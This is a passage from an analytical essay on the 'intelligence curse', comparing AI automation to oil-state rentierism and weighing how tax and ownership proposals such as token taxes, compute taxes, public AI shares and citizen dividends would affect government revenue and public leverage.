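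This criticism does not refute most of the intelligence curse argument. Davidson accepts that a government could become accountable only to a few thousand owners. *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) treats a similar outcome, in which AI concentrates the economy and breaks democratic institutions, as an unlikely but very severe risk.

Defenders of the disempowerment argument reply that owning property is a weaker protection than working. A worker whose savings disappear can still earn a living, but a person who lives on dividends or public payments has no other income if the government stops protecting or paying them. Davidson answers that property already depends entirely on the state. It does, but today most people can also withhold their labor. In the bargaining formula, losing that ability leaves people with less to fall back on.

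The two sides also disagree about timing. Davidson thinks the change would be gradual, so people could respond to it as it happened, with AI to help them. This assumes that they would keep enough influence to act. Workers may lose the power to strike years before the last of their jobs are automated, and by the time voters saw the need to tax AI companies, the companies could have become harder to tax.

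### Jobs and wages in 2026

Most people in rich countries still live mainly on wages or on pensions that workers' taxes help to pay. According to the OECD (2025), a group of mostly rich countries, tax revenue reached a record average of 34.1 percent of members' economic output in 2024, and taxes on labor drove the increase. Social security contributions rose as a share of output in 26 of 36 countries. These figures predate companies' wide use of AI agents, so they show how much revenue governments could lose but provide little evidence of AI's effects since then.

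The clearest sign of harm is among young workers. In a 2025 study of American payroll records, Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 16 percent compared with less exposed ones, while employment of experienced workers held steady. *Position* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026), which argues for taxes on AI use, cites this as a 16 percent rise in unemployment, but the study counted only jobs at the employers in the data, so some of the young people may have found work elsewhere. The study compared workers within the same firms, which helped rule out company-wide problems as the cause, but a few years of records from one payroll company can't settle the question.

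Labor's share of income is also falling in the United States. In late 2025 it was about 54 percent of business output, according to official figures, the lowest since records began in 1947. Most of the drop came after 2000 and before the current generation of AI, so AI can't have caused most of it. Long (2026) argues in *AI Is Not Going to Reduce Labor’s Share of Income*, published by a Washington think tank, that fears for the tax base are probably overstated and that governments should not redesign taxes on the assumption that wages will shrink.

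*AI's Economy and Its Political and Institutional Consequences* (2026) compares models of which occupations AI threatens and finds that their predictions differ widely, so forecasts offer little help. These differences may be why many people fear for their jobs while a majority seems optimistic about AI overall.

Even if AI eventually creates as many jobs as it destroys, workers could lose ground for a long time first. Irwin and colleagues point to Britain's early Industrial Revolution, when wages stagnated for about 40 years while output per worker grew quickly, a period economists call Engels' pause. Weavers who had lost their trade to power looms had too little bargaining power to claim a share of the gains. *Artificial Intelligence, Globalization, and Strategies for Economic Development* (Korinek and Stiglitz, 2021) adds that industry's need for labor later shifted politics in workers'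 favor, and that AI could reverse this.

### How far the comparison with oil holds

An oil state can sell its oil abroad even if its own people are poor. AI companies sell mostly to businesses and consumers in rich countries, and those businesses need customers with money. The industry as a whole therefore has a reason to keep people's incomes up, but each company has little reason to do so by itself. A firm that pays $1 million in wages might get $1,000 of it back in sales, so it still gains by replacing the workers. Only a government could act on behalf of all firms. Drago and Laine think companies could come to sell mainly to one another and to the rich.

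AI companies also need a lot from governments, including land, power connections and courts that enforce their contracts. Oil companies in Angola and Equatorial Guinea needed less because they brought their own guards, generators and foreign crews. A government that can withhold permits and power has more leverage over AI companies than those governments had over oil companies. Citizens benefit from this leverage only if they can influence the government, or if the law gives them or their towns a direct say, as local votes on data centers did in 2026.

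Widespread automation would be worse than an enclave in another respect, because an enclave sits beside an economy where people still work. Zambia's government still needed the taxpayers outside its copper mines, and Costa Rica's banana workers could leave to pick coffee. If AI did most kinds of work, workers would have no such alternative, and the government would lose wage taxes in every district at once.

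Rich democracies have stronger democratic institutions than most oil states had. Research cited by Drago and Laine finds that most states became less democratic after they discovered oil, but those with fairly strong democracies did not. In Brazil, oil money helped mayors stay in office mainly where local institutions were weak. Some readers of the essays objected that Norway and the Congo differ in too many ways to prove that institutions caused their contrasting fortunes. No democracy, including Norway, has yet gone a generation without needing most of its citizens' labor.

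Another objection to the analogy is that AI companies may not earn easy profits that a government could live on. An oil field keeps its value while its owner does nothing, but a developer that stops improving its models soon loses customers to a rival. If competition forces prices down, customers get the gains and little rent is left to tax. Korinek and Stiglitz expect less competition, because information technologies tend to produce a few dominant firms that serve the whole world. The profits might also go to owners of scarce inputs such as chips and power connections.

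Governments outside the United States and China, where most leading developers are based, have less control over AI than an oil state has over its wells. A company can put its next servers in another country, and it can move profits even faster by transferring ownership of its models to a subsidiary in a low-tax country. Korinek and Stiglitz note that no international system makes the winning countries compensate the losing ones. Many governments could therefore lose wage taxes without gaining AI revenue. They would still need their citizens' money, as Zambia's government did, but their citizens would have less of it.

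The analogy also leaves out motives other than money. Governments spend heavily on retired people, who pay little tax on wages, because retired people vote and because most workers expect to be old one day. Some officials also want to help people who pay little tax. In 2021 the US Congress expanded a tax credit for families with children, including those with little or no income, and child poverty fell by almost half. Congress let the expansion expire after a year, and child poverty rose again.

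### What governments would lose

In 2023, OECD countries raised 25.5 percent of their tax revenue from social security contributions and 23.7 percent from personal income tax, according to the OECD's *Revenue Statistics 2025* (2025). Corporate income tax supplied 11.9 percent and taxes on goods and services 31.2 percent, according to figures reproduced by the tax news site Regfollower.

Drago and Laine propose using the mix of government revenue as a warning sign. They note that corporate tax made up 11.5 percent of the average OECD country's revenue in 2022, while oil supplied about 30 percent of Norway's and 75 percent of Saudi Arabia's. They think the curse has begun when rich countries' budgets look more like those of oil states. By this test, little changed in 2023.

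The test can also give false alarms. Il Sole 24 Ore's *Tax revenue* (2026) reports that corporate tax rose from 12.3 percent of revenue in 2000 to 17.3 percent in 2023 across 135 jurisdictions. Most of that rise came before modern AI, so AI can't explain it. Ireland already gets more than a fifth of its tax revenue from corporate tax, much of it from a few American companies, yet it remains a well-functioning democracy. Most Irish adults still work, though, so Ireland doesn't show what would happen if they stopped.

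An imaginary country with an output of $1 trillion and the OECD's average tax take and mix of taxes shows how much revenue is at stake. If workers receive 60 percent of income, or $600 billion, the government collects about 28 cents in labor taxes on each dollar of wages and about 10 cents in corporate tax on each dollar of other income. This treats all personal income tax as a tax on wages, which somewhat overstates the revenue lost to automation, since people also pay it on pensions and investments.

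Suppose AI replaces a quarter of paid work, so wages fall by $150 billion. Amounts in the table are in billions of dollars.

| | Taxes on labor | Taxes on profits | Taxes on spending | Other taxes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before automation | 168 | 41 | 106 | 26 | 341 |
| The lost wages become profits at home | 126 | 56 | 106 | 26 | 314 |
| The lost wages become payments to foreign AI companies | 126 | 41 | 90 | 26 | 283 |
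| The profits stay at home and the economy grows by 10 percent | 139 | 61 | 117 | 26 | 343 |

If the profits stay at home, the government loses $27 billion, or 8 percent of its revenue, because it taxes profits much more lightly than wages. If the profits go abroad, people also spend less at home, and the loss rises to $58 billion, or 17 percent. This is the enclave's problem on a national scale, because the work is still done in the country but the income leaves. Economic growth of 10 percent would make up for the lost revenue, but the government would still have to pay for benefits and retraining for people who lost their jobs, and richer owners might save more of their income than the example assumes.

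Raising taxes on the remaining wages works only up to a point. Irwin and colleagues reproduce a formula from the economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood for the most that a government can collect from labor:

maximum labor tax revenue ÷ output = (1 − α) ÷ (1 + ε(1 − α)).

α is the share of income that goes to owners of capital, and ε measures how much less people work when the government taxes them more. If α is 0.4 and ε is 0.5, the maximum is 46 percent of output, far above the 17 percent in the example. But once workers receive only about 18 percent of income, the government would need a tax rate of about 92 percent to collect the same 17 percent.

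Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, propose relying more on taxes on consumption, which reach owners as well as workers because both spend money. Korinek and Lockwood would tax AI capital itself if, in a more distant future, AI systems used most of the economy's resources for purposes that never reach a human consumer. In a simple version of their model, the best yearly tax rate equals the rate at which people discount future benefits, which economists often put at about 4 percent.

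Their plan could have a political drawback that their model doesn't cover. Shoppers may hardly notice value-added tax, whereas property tax comes as a visible bill, which may be one reason Colombian towns made better use of it than of oil royalties. A government that replaced income tax with value-added tax might protect its revenue but make people less likely to ask where the money goes. Listing the tax separately on receipts, as American shops do with sales tax, would help.

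### What each proposal leaves the public

American politicians proposed several ways to tax or share in the AI industry during 2026. Proposals included taxes on tokens, the small units of text that AI models process, and a tax on the energy data centers use, according to Roll Call's *Artificial intelligence becomes ripe target for taxes* (2026). ITIF's *Bad Taxes Would Slow AI Innovation* (2026), which argues against taxing AI directly, notes that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has discussed a token tax and that OpenAI has suggested governments may need higher taxes on capital gains and corporate income.

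These proposals differ in how much money they would raise and how much influence they would give the public over AI companies and the government.

| Proposal | How companies might avoid it | What the public could use to press its demands |
|---|---|---|
| Token tax on personal use | Let customers run models on their own computers | A visible charge, if sellers list it on bills |
| Tax on computing or data center energy | Build in another country | Control over sites and power connections |
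| Profit tax | Record profits in a low-tax country | Audits, and the company's need for the country's customers |
| Public shares with votes | Challenge the law in court, or start new firms abroad | Board seats and a veto, which the government would hold |
| Citizen dividends | Depends on which tax or fund pays for them | Millions of recipients who would notice a cut |

#### Taxes on AI use

A token tax adds a percentage to what a customer pays to use a model, such as 10 cents on $1 of tokens. Irwin and colleagues favor it because the country where people use the AI collects the money, even if the model runs elsewhere. Cloud companies would check the number of tokens that developers report. If the cloud companies couldn't verify the number, officials would apply an average rate for that type of model or inspect its inner workings. Models that people run on their own machines would be harder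 to tax, and the countries where the big developers are based might use their power to block the tax.

A token tax would probably raise little. Korinek and Lockwood, like Irwin and colleagues, would charge it only on personal use, because taxing a company's tools discourages investment. That makes it essentially a small part of a general consumption tax. Suppose businesses in the imaginary country spend $50 billion a year on AI and households spend $10 billion. A 10 percent tax on households' spending would raise $1 billion, but the gap is $27 billion. Taxing businesses too would raise $6 billion in total, and closing the gap would take a 45 percent tax on both.

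Irwin and colleagues want governments to pass token taxes before they lose the incentive to do so. They cite Oman as a rentier state where most people live in abject poverty, but the poverty claim is wrong, as the country's fall in child deaths suggests. Token taxes would also not by themselves restore a government's need for workers, because a government funded by them would depend on AI companies and their customers for money.

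A bill in the US House of Representatives would tax AI tokens and, if AI caused mass unemployment, spend the revenue on jobs in housing construction, infrastructure, child care and elder care (Osmonbekov, 2026, *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*). These jobs would give people wages and the power to withhold their labor. But many of the workers would depend on the government for their pay, and officials could use the jobs to win votes, as Brazilian mayors may have done with municipal jobs.

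#### Taxes on computing and profits

A tax on computing is easier to enforce because officials can count chips and read electricity meters. Virginia already taxes the electricity that its data centers use. Korinek and Lockwood warn that while people still consume most of what the economy produces, such taxes discourage useful investment. They would delay the taxes until people no longer consume most of it. A country that imposed such a tax alone could also drive new data centers elsewhere.

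Taxing only profits above a normal return, much as Norway does with oil, would avoid this problem in principle, but AI would be harder to tax than oil. A developer's huge profits may come from a risky bet that usually fails, and a tax that ignores the failures will discourage the next attempt. Officials would also have to establish where a company earned its profits, which is difficult because a model doesn't have a location in the way that an oil field does.

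#### Public ownership

Senator Bernie Sanders's bill would give the public the most formal power. It would impose a one-time 50 percent tax on the stock of the largest AI firms and put the shares in a public fund (PYMNTS, *Senate Bill Would Require AI Firms to Yield Half Ownership to Public*, 2026). The fund could pay dividends and finance housing and other needs (Roll Call, *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders*, 2026). The bill covers firms with at least $200 million in annual revenue, according to Yang (2026) on the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn. The government would get equal representation on these firms' boards and could block decisions that harm the public.

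Board seats would give officials information that tax auditors struggle to get, and a veto would let them block company conduct as well as financial decisions. But whoever ran the government would hold these powers. A president who controlled half the votes at every large AI company could use them against opponents, and a government that depended on AI dividends might hesitate to regulate the companies paying them, much as Chile's mining provinces sided with the copper companies.

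The bill is also far from becoming law. Congressional researchers warned in August that the stake could face constitutional challenges, according to IANS's *US bill seeks 50 pc stake in AI companies* (2026). Sanders says the idea has support in both parties, but that the industry threatens members of Congress with unlimited spending on campaign ads if they try to regulate it. If he is right, AI companies can already punish lawmakers politically for taxing or regulating them.

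#### Dividends and personal shares

Dividends alone would not replace many wages soon. If the covered companies were worth $3 trillion in total, the public fund would hold $1.5 trillion. Spending 4 percent of that a year would pay each American about $175. The payments would grow if AI companies took over much more of the economy, which is also when people would need them most. By then, AI could also make basic goods cheaper, so each dollar would buy more.

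A dividend gives everyone who receives it a reason to object to cuts, but governments can still cut it. Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from an oil-funded investment fund since 1982. In 2016 the governor vetoed about half of the money, and in 2017 the state supreme court ruled that lawmakers had to approve the dividend each year like other spending. The next governor won in 2018 after promising to restore full payments, but the legislature didn't fund them.

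Korinek and Lockwood also discuss universal basic capital, which would give people their own stakes in AI companies. A government can shrink a dividend by changing its budget, but to reclaim these stakes it would have to take property from millions of people. When the leading AI developers were private companies, most Americans had no legal way to buy their shares, so a program like this could reach people who had been unable to invest. But owners could sell their stakes. In 1992, Russia gave its citizens vouchers for shares in state companies, and many sold them cheaply because they needed the money, which helped a small group of buyers take control of much of the country's industry.
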